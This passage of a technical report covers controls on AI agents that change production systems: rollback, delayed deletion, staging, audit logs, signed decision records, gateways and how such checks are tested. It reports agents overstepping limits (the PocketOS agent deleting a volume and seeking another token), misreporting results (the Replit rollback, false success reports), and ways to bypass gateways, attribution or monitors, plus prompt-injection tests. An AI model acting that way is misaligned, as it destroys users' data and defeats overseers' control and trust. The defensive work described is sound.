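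How to classify an operation is often debatable. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools. When Sufi later reviewed a sample, also with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were stricter. An organisation should therefore test whether it can reverse a change instead of relying on a label.

Their tests also show that a successful restoration can do harm. An agent edited a file, a colleague then edited a different paragraph, and restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work every time. A program that merged the two histories removed only the agent's edit, but when both had changed the same line, it had to stop and leave the decision to a person. In a database, removing a table that an agent had created also removed a row someone else had added to it later. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, so a simple comparison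 of the two states would not have revealed the loss. A rollback also changes state, so it needs a drift check as much as the original change did.

Waghmare and Sufi found that requiring approval only for actions that are hard to reverse would not have reduced interruptions. Across records of 1,209 harmless agent runs, their rules would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 under a simpler read/write rule. To reduce the number of requests, an organisation has to make more of its operations reversible.

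### Delay, staging, gradual rollout and backups

After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the dashboard's 48-hour deletion delay to API deletions, as its *Changelog #0288* confirms. This is **soft deletion**, in which the system marks data as deleted at once but destroys it later. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting a volume's backups.

The delay before a deletion becomes permanent has to be longer than people take to notice the mistake. PocketOS lost its volume on a Friday, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday. Crane noticed quickly, but the owner of a rarely used archive might not look until Monday, and a volume used only by a quarterly accounting job would need a delay of months. The agent also must not be able to end the delay itself. If the same credential can delete a volume and then purge it, the agent can still destroy the data permanently by making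 two calls instead of one.

Delay has drawbacks. The company keeps paying for the storage, and a deletion meant to free space on a full disk doesn't do so until the delay ends. Personal data may stay on the disk after a customer has asked for its removal. Urgent changes can't wait, since blocking an attacker's address is useless two days later. Often only the destructive part of a change needs to be delayed. An agent could detach a volume today, which would reveal any program that still depends on it, and the system could destroy the data next month.

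**Staging** collects changes without applying them, so that someone can review the whole set. Railway's dashboard shows the difference between the current and proposed setup before a user applies the changes. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's own agent must submit destructive operations to this review.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back an agent's changes until its entire task is complete. The agent edits a shadow copy of the files, and outgoing messages wait in an outbox. The software then checks all the steps together and either applies them all or discards them. This can catch a leak that no single step reveals. For example, an agent investigating an outage might read logs that contain a secret key, summarise them, and post the summary, with the key in it, to a chat channel. Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in the researchers' tests, while their adaptations of existing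 defences stopped 14.

Staging suits files and messages better than repairs to a live system. An agent that restarts a service has to see whether the restart helped before it can choose the next step, and a shadow copy may not show that. Cordon also can't recall a message after releasing it.

A **gradual rollout** exposes a change to real conditions but limits the damage. An engineer applies the change to a few servers, watches the error rate and continues only if it doesn't rise. If an agent installs a faulty release on 2 of 100 servers that share the traffic equally, about 2% of requests fail instead of all of them. This works only if the change can be applied in parts and its faults appear quickly. An agent can't delete 2% of a database as a trial, and a slow memory leak might not show until every server has the new release.

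Backups are the last resort, and they help only if they are outside the blast radius. The identity that can delete the data should have no control over the backups. Railway's offsite backups met this condition, but Crane didn't know about them. The owner also needs to know where the backups are and to have practised restoring one. Even a perfect restoration loses any changes made after the last backup.

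### Agents that reverse their own repairs

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that diagnose and repair faults in cloud systems and can undo their own repairs. Before a repair, the system saves the current state. It then runs at most 20 commands and compares the severity of the problem before and after, using a weighted sum of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. If the severity has risen, a separate undo agent works backwards through a list of the commands and restores what they changed. It follows the list mechanically, so the recovery doesn't depend on a model choosing the right steps.

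STRATUS refuses any action it can't undo, or replaces it with one it can. For example, if an agent asks to delete a file, the system moves the file to a backup volume instead. Only one agent at a time may make changes. On two sets of test problems, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents using the same models, which included GPT-4o. Reversibility made the agents safer, and it also helped them repair more faults because they could undo one repair and try another.

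The formal guarantee that a repair never makes things worse does not cover the time before a failed repair is undone. In one example from the paper, installing a bad release raises the severity from 15 to 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15, and customers would notice the problem in the meantime. The severity measure also covers only what monitoring can detect. Deleting old backups triggers no alert, so only the rule against irreversible actions would stop it, and the researchers acknowledge that their rules may not recognise every destructive command. They also say that perfect undo remains difficult when a change affects an application's own data or an outside system.

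*POLAR* (2026) criticises designs like this because a reviewer can inspect the rollback only after the action has run. It works out the recovery path beforehand, so the lack of one can be a reason to refuse the action. Doing this would make the rollback line in an execution contract more reliable, since that line may otherwise describe a recovery that isn't possible.

Rollback is still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, calls it the rarest capability it examined and finds that reversing outside effects is rarer still. Commercial products do exist. Techzine's *Rubrik brings Agent Cloud to AWS Bedrock* (2025) reports that Rubrik, a data-protection company, claims it can undo agents' actions without downtime or data loss, though not every feature was active when the article appeared.

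### What a rollback cannot recover

Leaked data is the clearest case of harm that can't be undone, whether the data got out through an open firewall port or a stolen password. Replacing the password prevents further logins, but the intruder still knows what they have already read. Waghmare and Sufi classify intentional disclosure as irreversible even when the sender can delete the message, because deleting it doesn't make the people who saw it forget it.

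An organisation can compensate for other effects but not reverse them. It can refund a customer whom an agent charged twice, but the customer may have gone overdrawn by then. It can restart a service after an outage, but it has lost the orders that customers placed elsewhere. It can't rely on reversal to make these actions safe, so it has to apply its strictest checks before execution. It can also hold each outgoing data transfer for a few minutes while someone reviews it, if the delay is acceptable.

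## Keeping records that explain a decision

After an agent does irreversible damage, the company still has to find out what happened, who allowed it and which control to fix. The investigation usually starts with the cloud provider's audit log.

### What an audit log entry contains

AWS's *How do I use CloudTrail to search for actions* shows a complete CloudTrail entry for a volume deletion in 2019. The table lists the entry's main fields, with definitions from AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*.

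| Field | Value in the example | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| `eventTime` | 2019-02-15, 00:48:05 UTC | When AWS completed the request |
| `userIdentity` | Role `Admin`, session `jdoe` | Whose credentials the caller used, and of what kind |
| `eventSource` and `eventName` | `ec2.amazonaws.com`, `DeleteVolume` | The service and the operation |
| `awsRegion` | `us-east-1` | The region that received the request |
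| `sourceIPAddress` | A placeholder | The network address of the caller |
| `userAgent` | `aws-cli`, on a Mac | The program that sent the request |
| `requestParameters` | The volume's identifier | What the caller asked for |
| `responseElements` | `true` | What AWS returned |
| `requestID` and `eventID` | Two long codes | Identifiers for the request and the entry |

An entry for a failed call can also contain an error code and message. AWS has added fields to CloudTrail entries since 2019, such as details of the encrypted connection, but there is still no field for a reason or an approver. If the request parameters exceed 100 KB, CloudTrail omits them, so the entry for a very large request can lack details an investigator needs.

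### A nine-second deletion and a five-minute log

Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured how long CloudTrail entries took to arrive in the accounts of Tracebit, a security company. AWS states an average of about five minutes. Tracebit's average was about two and a half, and 99% of its entries arrived within slightly more than five. Fewer than one in 3,000 took over ten minutes, but the slowest took more than 16 hours.

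If the nine-second deletion at PocketOS had happened on AWS, a CloudTrail entry with the average delay would have arrived more than two minutes after the data was gone. In Tracebit's quietest region, nearly every entry took the full five minutes. Cox infers that CloudTrail starts a timer at the first event and delivers a batch when the timer runs out. If so, the entry for a lone destructive call in a quiet region would arrive after close to the longest normal delay.

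Faster delivery wouldn't prevent that kind of loss, because the entry describes a request that AWS has already completed, but it could limit a longer series of mistakes. Suppose an agent deletes 40 volumes, one every 90 seconds. If the first entry arrives after five minutes and an alarm immediately blocks the agent, the company loses four volumes instead of 40. This works only if the first entry is enough to trigger the alarm.

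### Who acted, and for whom

The 2019 entry could look the same if a coding agent on jdoe's laptop had run the command with jdoe's credentials. Automated services can also hide who acted. A reader commented on AWS's page about an entry that listed an AWS image-building service as both the address and the program. The reader could not find out which user had triggered the call, even after comparing the entry with records from outside AWS.

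*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a way to trace actions to agents running on laptops. Claude Code, Codex and other coding agents set environment variables, which are named values that the programs they start can read, including the agent's session number. The company's login service can add to its token whether a person or an agent is acting, which agent, and the session number. A recent AWS feature copies those details into CloudTrail, so an investigator can trace a deleted storage bucket to the session that deleted it.

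Steele notes that agents generally don't try to hide. But if detection relies on these variables, an agent following a planted instruction could presumably clear them before making the call. Platform-assigned identities, like the ones AWS now has in preview, are harder to remove.

Knowing which agent acted doesn't establish who is responsible for it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises that specific people should answer for an organisation's agents, and that the organisation should record the agents' activity, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026).

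### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

A justified deletion and a mistaken one can produce log entries that differ only in their identifiers and times. Neither entry shows which ticket the agent had read, whether a backup existed or who approved the change.

An agent's own explanation of why it acted is weak evidence, though asking for one is the easiest way to fill this gap. A language model writes an explanation by producing text that fits the conversation so far. It can reread the transcript, but it has no record of the computation that selected the action. By then the conversation also includes the outcome, and the question itself may suggest an answer. An agent asked why it ignored a rule is likely to apologize for ignoring it, whether or not the rule affected the action. If an attacker's instruction caused the action, that instruction may still be in the conversation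 and influence the explanation too.

The recorded cases are another reason for caution. The PocketOS agent's written "confession" cited a rule about git, the Replit agent was wrong about the rollback, and the agents in Li's tests usually reported success after duplicating an action. People could check those statements against the rules and the results, but an agent's statement about its own motives is much harder to check.

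An explanation can still give an investigator a lead, such as a file to open. A reason the agent gave before acting is somewhat better evidence, because the outcome could not have influenced it, but it remains the agent's claim.

The text the agent read and the calls it made are more useful, because an investigator with a complete copy can run the same model many times against simulated tools, with and without a suspicious comment in the ticket. If the agent deletes the volume in 40 of 50 runs with the comment and in one of 50 without it, the comment was probably a cause. The test requires the same model version, which the vendor may have withdrawn.

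The investigator also needs to know what made up the agent at the time. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that a bad choice by the model, a manipulated tool description and a compromised software component can all lead to the same harmful action. Ordinary controls don't record enough to tell these causes apart. A fuller record would therefore include the versions of the agent's model, instructions, tool descriptions and software.

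### What a decision record adds

A **decision record** states what an agent proposed, what was known at the time and which rule or person allowed it. In He and Yu's Sovereign Assurance Boundary, the record has two linked parts. The system signs the grant before the change, and the gateway signs an outcome record afterwards, which contains the time, the result and a hash of the system's new state. Because the grant is signed before the result, nobody can rewrite the reasons to suit the outcome without being noticed.

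Suppose a cleanup agent proposes to delete the volume in AWS's example, and a gateway deletes it. The table compares the two records of that change. The gateway's role and the details in the last column are invented.

| Question | Audit log entry | Decision record |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | `DeleteVolume` succeeded at 00:48:05 | The same, with a hash of the volume list afterwards |
| Who acted? | The role `change-gateway` | The cleanup agent proposed the change and the gateway executed it |
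| What was the proposal? | The volume's identifier | Delete this volume if nothing has it attached; to undo, restore last night's backup |
| What was known? | No entry | The hash of a file holding the ticket, a year of attachment records and a restore test |
| Which rules applied? | No entry | Volume deletion policy, version 14 |
| Who reviewed it? | No entry | A backup validator at 00:29 and the volume's owner at 00:41 |
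| What did the grant allow? | No entry | One deletion of this volume between 00:42 and 00:52 |

Policy engines often keep their own records, which fall between the two. Each signed entry from Uchibeke's engine lists the agent, tool, parameters, decision and time. Entries for refusals also include a reason code, such as one for an exceeded limit. An objection from He and Yu is that a policy engine's record of its query and result omits the wider evidence and the validators' votes.

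The audit log is still useful alongside the decision record. AWS returns an identifier with each response and writes the same identifier in the log, so a gateway can copy it into the decision record and a program can compare the two sets of records. A deletion in the log without a matching decision record suggests that a person or an agent bypassed the gateway.

### Whether anyone can trust the record

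AWS writes CloudTrail's entries, so the agent can't choose what goes into them. Many agent programs also keep their own histories, which are easier for the agent or its operator to alter. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that when one party writes, stores and displays the record of its own behaviour, the record is good enough for debugging but not for settling a dispute.

The same objection applies to a cloud provider that supplies the agent's platform, the policy engine and the log. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that such a provider's customers still need ways to test whether the controls work as intended. In the disagreement over Amazon's Cost Explorer outage, for example, Amazon presumably has records of whether the engineer approved Kiro's plan, but outsiders haven't seen them.

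A **hash chain** makes later changes to a record visible. Each record includes the hash of the one before it, so that

*hᵢ* = *H*(*rᵢ*, *hᵢ₋₁*)

where *rᵢ* is the content of record *i* and *H* is the hash function. If someone edits record 40, its hash no longer matches the copy in record 41. The editor could recalculate every later hash as well, so a system usually signs the records too. Oswal and Cadeddu's ledger does both, using a key that never leaves a separate key service. They concede that an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could still rewrite the history and sign it again.

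An outside witness can expose such a rewrite. Suppose a company sends its latest hash and the number of records to an auditor every hour. If someone rewrites the chain, its hashes won't match the auditor's copies. Cutting records off the end leaves a shorter but valid chain, which the auditor can detect from the record count. The auditor doesn't need to see the records. The company could still alter a record unnoticed before it sends the first hash that covers it.

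AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes a similar optional feature. Every hour, CloudTrail creates a digest file with a hash of each log file from that hour. AWS signs the digest and includes the previous digest's signature. Since AWS holds the signing key, a customer's own administrator can't forge a log file without detection. But the digests go to the same storage bucket as the logs, so an identity that can empty the bucket can destroy both, although the gap would be visible.

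The feature checks nothing until someone runs AWS's validation command, which starts with the newest digest and works backwards. Oswal and Cadeddu built an automatic verifier for their own ledger, but it verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. They also had to correct an export that could report itself as complete without establishing that it was. A monitor should therefore count the records the verifier has checked, and occasionally include a damaged one to test whether the verifier detects it.

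Signing also takes time. If every decision must wait for its place in a signed chain, requests queue behind one another. Oswal and Cadeddu suggest saving the decision safely, answering the agent, and signing the record shortly afterwards. This is faster, but someone could alter the record without a trace in the short time before it is signed.

Like the hash of the evidence in a grant, none of these methods makes a false entry true.

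### What replaying a decision can establish

To replay a decision, a program applies the recorded rules to the recorded facts and compares the result with the original. This works well for fixed rules, because the same inputs always give the same answer. A different answer means the record is incomplete, somebody has altered it, or the original engine didn't work as intended.

The program needs every input, including the time. The earlier Cedar rule required a backup less than a day old, so a replay using the current time would refuse a deletion that the rule had correctly allowed. The program also needs the old definitions. If "delete volume" once meant moving a volume to a recycle bin and now means destroying it, the name alone would mislead someone reading an old record. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore keep every version of a definition and link each record to the one that applied.

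To replay a decision, the company has to keep the evidence as well as its hash, because nobody can reconstruct the evidence from the hash. The company can use the hash to confirm that the stored evidence is unchanged.

He and Yu report 100% "replay completeness" for their prototype, meaning that every record had replayable schema context, the structure needed for a replay. This doesn't show that every replay reached the original decision, or that the decision was right.

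Judgements by models and people are harder to replay. A program can confirm that three validators signed the same proposal and that their votes met the threshold, but the models that cast them might vote differently if run again. The program can't repeat the owner's decision at all. A successful replay shows that the system followed its procedure on the recorded facts, but not that the facts were true or the procedure adequate.

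After an incident, He and Yu's system can also re-evaluate recent grants under an updated policy. If the company now requires a restore test before every deletion, the system lists the earlier deletions that went ahead without one. Staff can then check those volumes while the backups still exist.

### What logs do well

Some problems are visible only over a long period. An agent might widen a firewall rule slightly every week, with a good reason each time, until half the company can reach a private database. Dogwood's rules don't look back far enough to catch this, but a search of six months of logs could find it. Similarly, He and Yu recommend regular audits of their ledger because organisations can gradually get used to giving agents more freedom.

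CloudTrail's optional Insights feature creates an event when an account's calls differ significantly from their usual pattern, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*. It is better suited to detecting a sudden burst of deletions than a slow change, which may become part of the usual pattern. AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* warns that log files aren't an ordered trace of calls, so investigators must sort the entries by time to see the sequence of events.

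Refusals show where the rules need revision. Oswal and Cadeddu's system records each type of action an agent attempts that the rules don't define, so an administrator can decide whether to allow it. It keeps one row per type rather than one per attempt, because a refused agent may retry in a loop and fill the table. Past decisions can also serve as test cases for new rules.

Records of approvals help hold reviewers to account. He and Yu list analysing approval trends as a defence against careless approval. If one engineer has approved 300 proposals in a row, each within a few seconds, the company should find out whether they are reading them. The records also protect careful reviewers, who can show what evidence they had at the time.

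### Storage and sensitive data

Decision records take up little space. Those of He and Yu average 3.4 KB per action, so a company making 1,000 changes a day would add about 1.2 GB a year. The evidence behind the records can be far larger. If each decision relied on 5 MB of measurements, logs and agent transcripts, the same company would add about 1.8 TB a year. The company could reasonably keep full evidence for deletions and changes to access rights, and much less for routine restarts.

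The content of that evidence is a greater concern than its size. Diagnostic logs may contain customers' names, transcripts may contain passwords, and firewall settings would help an attacker. Providers remove some secrets themselves. In one of AWS's sample log entries, a placeholder replaces the secret part of a newly created key. For actions that nobody has classified yet, Oswal and Cadeddu store only the parameters' names, in a table with no column for their values.

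Leaving out values protects people but makes a decision harder to reconstruct. A company can instead keep the evidence in a restricted store and put only its hash in the permanent chain. It can then delete personal data on schedule without breaking the chain, although after that it can no longer replay the decision in full. A plain hash doesn't hide a value with few possibilities, such as a phone number, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, as long as the company stores that value with the evidence and deletes both together.

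The agent shouldn't have access to this store, where it might find a forgotten credential.

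## Putting the check into service and testing it

An agent that finds a forgotten credential can change production without submitting a proposal to anyone. A company should therefore introduce the check in this order:

1. List every route by which a person or program can change production, because the check can't govern a route nobody knows about.
2. Remove the agent's standing credentials, so that its changes have to go through the gateway.
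3. Run the check without letting it block anything, and compare its decisions with what happened. This exposes bad rules before they stop useful work.
4. Enforce the check for irreversible actions, and then extend it to other kinds of action one at a time.

If the company began with enforcement, it would obstruct work that goes through the gateway while leaving the other routes open.

### Finding every route

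**Complete mediation** means that every route to a protected change goes through the check. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) treats this as a property of the whole deployment, separate from the rules for a valid grant. Even if a gateway verifies every grant correctly, an agent with another credential could bypass the gateway and make the change without a grant.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, define the condition for an action *a* as follows:

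*closed*(*a*) ⇔ for every available path π with the same effect as *a*: *governed*(π) **or** *denied*(π)

The definition covers every path with the same effect, so protecting the `DeleteVolume` call isn't enough if a release pipeline can also delete volumes. A company that has covered 39 of 40 paths still can't claim that agents are unable to delete a volume without approval. The agent at PocketOS looked for another token when its own access failed, and an agent like that may well find the remaining path.

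He and Yu list direct API access, shell credentials, remote sessions, sub-agents, administrative programs and inherited tokens among the routes to look for. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) pairs each family of actions with a check that nothing can bypass the gate. An inventory for storage volumes might apply both ideas like this:

| Route | How an agent could use it | Test with a disposable volume |
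|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's API | It finds a key in a configuration file | Try the deletion with every credential the agent can read |
| The release pipeline | It edits a file that the pipeline applies | Submit an edit that removes the volume |
| A remote shell | It logs in to a server whose role can delete volumes | Run the deletion from that server |
| Another agent or a playbook | It asks one that has broader rights | Request the deletion through each one |
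| The emergency account | It finds the stored password | Look for the password from the agent's environment |

The list also has to cover more than one provider. Madelein van der Hout of Forrester told Observer that large companies will run agents across different clouds and platforms, and that the industry hasn't fully worked out how to govern them together.

An inventory of routes is rarely complete. If a search has an independent 2% chance of missing each of 50 routes, it finds all of them only about 36% of the time. Making the target reject requests from everyone except the gateway is safer, as He and Yu do in their Sovereign Execution Broker. On AWS, an organisation-wide policy denies high-risk operations to every identity except the gateway and the sessions it creates. On Kubernetes, the agents' accounts have no right to alter protected objects, and an admission module rejects changes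 that lack the gateway's mark. A forgotten key may still authenticate, but the target won't carry out a deletion requested with it. Where a service offers no such control, someone has to find and revoke each key.

### Removing credentials, then watching

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a gateway that runs outside the agent's machine, ranks three ways to stop an agent from bypassing it. The weakest is a program that scans the agent's configuration for tools that overlap with the gateway. A stronger one puts the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest keeps all secrets in the gateway, so a tool that bypasses it has no credentials to use.

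Removing credentials can also reveal routes that the inventory missed, because jobs that relied on those credentials stop working. It is sensible to disable a key for a while before deleting it, so that it can be re-enabled if an infrequent job, such as a monthly billing run, still needs it.

The gateway can now execute the agent's calls while the check only records what it would have decided. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a version of this for single policies. A trial policy evaluates live requests alongside the enforced policies, and AWS counts "decision flips", the requests whose outcome the trial policy would have changed. According to AWS, if the count stays at zero, enforcing the policy won't block current traffic. But a prohibition with a misspelled label would also produce no flips, because it would never match a request. The count also doesn't show how several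 new policies would act together, because AWS evaluates each trial policy separately.

An engineer has to decide whether each flip is a mistake or a correct refusal. The outcome of the change is useful evidence, but an unjustified deletion can look harmless until a quarterly job needs the deleted volume. The engineer should therefore also review a sample of the changes the check would have allowed and judge each one by the facts available at the time.

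*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a similar trial of a monitor that checks agents' output rather than authorizing their actions. On its first production run, the monitor raised a false alarm about star ratings that legitimately repeated across about ten sources. The developers corrected the rule that day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without an alarm. If the monitor had been blocking output from the start, the same false alarm would have recurred daily. The 26 days without an alarm are evidence that the correction worked, but not that the monitor would catch a real fault.

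Wang (2026) also points out in *ZeroGate* that a check in this mode can't show that it prevents anything, because harmful changes still go through during the trial. Irreversible changes should therefore still require a person's approval. Wang recommends two tests before enforcement begins: trying a direct call with the agent's actual credentials, and stopping the gate to confirm that no other program can make the change.

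The check should cover irreversible actions first because a harmful one that gets through can't be undone. These actions are also usually a small share of the total, so wrong refusals interrupt little work and a person can review each refusal.

Deciding when an agent may act without a person's approval is harder. One proposed threshold is that people approve about 95% of an action type's proposals without changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) traces this threshold to a single practitioner's article and notes that the figure is "stated, not measured". A high approval rate may also reflect habit, so the results of past changes are a better guide. For irreversible actions, the practitioner's article always requires a person's approval.

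### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Harmful changes admitted | Harmful proposals allowed ÷ all harmful proposals |
| Legitimate changes refused | Legitimate proposals refused ÷ all legitimate proposals |
| Added delay | Time from proposal to completed change, minus the time it takes without the check |
| Share sent to people | Proposals that need human review ÷ all proposals |
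| Time to revoke | Time from the order to cancel a permission until nothing can use it |

The rates of harmful changes admitted and safe changes blocked need to be measured together, because a check that refuses everything admits no harmful changes. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, measured both with 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a safe twin that had the same request and command but a harmless program behind the command. Their own approver, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox and examines its effects before deciding. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks under Caper, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems, and Caper blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. The method suits commands whose effects stay inside a container. It can't try out the deletion of a real cloud volume, because restoring the container wouldn't bring the volume back.

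A count of blocked actions can also hide a broken check. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, asked a small model to review 80 forbidden and 80 lawful requests and to explain its decisions in a fixed format. None of the forbidden requests went ahead, but the model had correctly refused only 22 of them. The software blocked the other 58 by default because the model's answers didn't fit the format. Only 10 of the lawful requests succeeded. When they forced the model to produce valid output, 71 lawful requests succeeded and still no forbidden one did. A company should therefore count failed reviews separately from refusals.

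The delay a check adds depends on whether the time spent preparing the approval is counted. Wang compared approval at the moment of execution with approval prepared in advance, in 4,800 uploads to cloud storage. With 32 uploads running at once, preparing approvals in advance cut the 95th-percentile delay of the final check from 334 milliseconds to 9.8. But the average time from the start of preparation to a verified upload rose from about half a second to two seconds, so early preparation helps only if the agent would have been waiting anyway.

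How long revocation takes depends on what the company is cancelling. He and Yu describe a gateway that refuses cancelled grants within seconds, but an AWS credential it has already issued can last 15 minutes. Malik and colleagues report that a change to the written rules at Microsoft takes effect within 30 seconds of approval.

### The daily load

Suppose that a company's agents attempt 450 operations a day, as Microsoft's do. If the check wrongly refuses 0.3% of them, the company gets 450 × 0.003 = 1.35 wrong refusals a day, or about 490 a year. If 10% of operations go to people and each review takes three minutes, the reviewers need

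450 × 0.10 × 3 = 135 minutes a day

That is manageable for a team, but the total depends heavily on both assumptions. At ten minutes each, the same 45 reviews would take seven and a half hours. The Sovereign Assurance Boundary prototype still sent 31.8% of proposals to people, and reviewing that share would take about seven hours at three minutes each. The work also arrives unevenly. If an outage produces 20 proposals for review in an hour, one engineer could spend the whole hour approving repairs.

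When harmful proposals are rare, most refusals can be mistakes even if the check wrongly refuses few safe proposals. Assume that one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and that the check catches 96% of those. The check then correctly refuses about 0.43 proposals a day and wrongly refuses 1.35, so roughly three refusals in four are mistakes. Engineers who notice this may start to treat every refusal as an error and look for ways around the check. Each refusal should include the condition that failed, so that someone can see whether the problem is a missing backup or a badly written rule.

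### How much testing supports a claim

Suppose a check passes *n* independent test cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 95% confidence, the true failure rate is therefore no higher than about 3/*n*.

| Cases without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
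|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*Parallax* (2026), which presents another check on agents' actions, reports that its default configuration blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. The true rate of wrong refusals could still be 6%, or 27 a day in the example above. A stricter configuration blocked 18 of the 50.

In the measure of harmful changes admitted, *n* counts only harmful cases. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, a test of 3,000 ordinary proposals might contain three harmful ones, and catching all three would establish very little. A company with 450 proposals a day would need about 18 years to collect 3,000 harmful ones, so it has to construct most of its harmful cases, preferably from its own past incidents and near misses.

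The cases also have to be independent. Running one case 1,000 times through fixed rules is still one test. A model's answers can vary, but repeating a case only measures how the model handles that case. Jing and colleagues made 4,800 calls in one experiment, all on the same 200 inputs from 50 scenarios, so they grouped the results by scenario instead of treating each call as new evidence. Wu and colleagues' 102 dangerous tasks are variations on 13 projects. Using 4,800 or 102 as *n* in the 3/*n* rule would overstate what either set can prove.

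The rule also assumes that the test cases resemble what the check will face later, which isn't true when someone is attacking it. Suppose one wording in a million gets a harmful proposal past a validator. A random sample of 3,000 wordings has a 0.3% chance of including one that works, but an attacker can keep trying variations until one does and then reuse it. Testing against manipulation therefore needs people who know how the check works and have time to adapt as they try to defeat it. If they fail, the result applies to those people and that amount of effort, and doesn't give a failure rate for attackers in general.

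### Tests by outsiders

Most published figures on these checks come from the people who designed them, including He and Yu, Uchibeke, Wang and Microsoft engineers. Microsoft's report at least describes a system in daily use.

Jing and colleagues compared eight configurations of models and guardrails built by others. Each scenario keeps the action the same and changes only the evidence of permission, for example by withdrawing a delegation. Two configurations agreed with the human experts on all 160 test cases. On another 1,215 requests from public policy examples, one of the two, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, wrongly refused 174 of the 767 lawful requests. The other, a larger Qwen model, wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten. Adding the OpenAI model as a second reviewer prevented the wrong approval but blocked 171 lawful requests.

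*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five defences, including Claude Code's auto mode, to find harmful calls they would allow if an agent proposed them. Ordinary attack tests miss many of these. In one task, a banking agent has to raise a rent payment, and planted text contains an instruction to redirect a different payment. If the agent ignores the instruction, the test records no attack, even if the defence would have let the transfer through. The study therefore submitted such calls directly to the defence at every point where the agent could act, and gave more weight to irreversible ones. Two defences left agents with almost the same amount of unnecessary power, but the task completion rate was 37 percentage points higher with one than with the other. A company can test its own check in the same way, by submitting bad proposals itself instead of waiting for the agent to make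 them.

The two studies show how well the decision-making component can recognise permission, but neither covers a complete system with a gateway, live evidence and real infrastructure. A company would need to know more before relying on the component.

### When the check fails

In June 2025, a faulty policy check caused a major outage at Google Cloud. According to Google's incident report, which the software company Ventrata copied to its status page, Google had added new quota checks to a system called Service Control. Google released the code region by region, but never tested the new checks during the release because no policy used them. Two weeks later, someone added a policy with blank fields. The policy data spread around the world almost at once, and Service Control crashed repeatedly wherever it read the data. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes Google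 as saying that a feature flag, a switch for turning on new code gradually, would have exposed the fault in staging.

Google's remedy included making the check **fail open**, which means letting requests through when the check isn't working. A check that **fails closed** refuses them. Failing open is reasonable for a quota check, because a customer who briefly exceeds a limit does less harm than an outage for everyone. When an agent tries to delete a volume, failing closed is better, since the deletion can usually wait. A company can choose between the two for each kind of action. While the check is down, it might let an agent restart a service that stores no data if a simple local rule allows it, but hold every irreversible action until the check recovers.

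As He and Yu acknowledge, their gateway is a single point of failure, and an outage stops every change by an agent. Even if it works 99.9% of the time, agents can't make changes for almost nine hours a year. Those hours may coincide with other outages, especially if the gateway runs on the same infrastructure. A company needs to cancel permissions within seconds, but it should release new rules in stages because, as Google's case shows, a bad rule can spread just as quickly.

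### Emergency access

People need emergency access to production, called **break-glass** access, for when the check is down or wrongly refuses an urgent repair. At Microsoft, people can reach network devices directly only through a break-glass procedure, which agents can't use. In He and Yu's design, an operator signs an override under a separate policy, and the gateway verifies the signature, carries out the change and raises an alert. Because this override requires a working gateway, a company also needs an emergency account that doesn't depend on the gateway.

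The account is another route to production, so it belongs in the inventory. The agent must not be able to read its password, and each use should alert someone immediately, end after a short time and lead to a review. Engineers should also practise using the account, or they may find during an outage that the password has expired.

Wang warns against an emergency path hidden in ordinary retry logic, where software that can't reach the check tries again without it. An attacker, or an agent that keeps retrying, could then get past the check by making it unavailable. Stopping the gateway during a test and observing what the agent's software does next should reveal any such path.

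Agents in Microsoft's system act with the authority of a person who must have an active session, so an agent may be unable to respond to an incident while that person is asleep. A permanent session would solve this but would bring back standing access. It is safer to have someone on call who can delegate authority for one incident.

### The keys behind the check

Removing credentials from agents concentrates power in the check, which makes it a more valuable target for attackers than any one agent's token was. The gateway can make every change that any agent might need, and whoever holds the key that signs grants can approve any of those changes. KedgeFlow's guarantees fail if its issuer is compromised, according to He and Yu.

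This is still an improvement if the company protects that target better than it protected the scattered tokens. It can keep the signing key in a separate service that never releases it. It can also run separate gateways for networks, databases and storage, so that a break-in at one doesn't expose the others. The production systems can refuse a few operations, such as deleting audit logs, even from the gateway. Agents should not have permission to edit the rules, the list of trusted signing keys or the gateway's own software, because an agent that can change any of these can approve its own actions.
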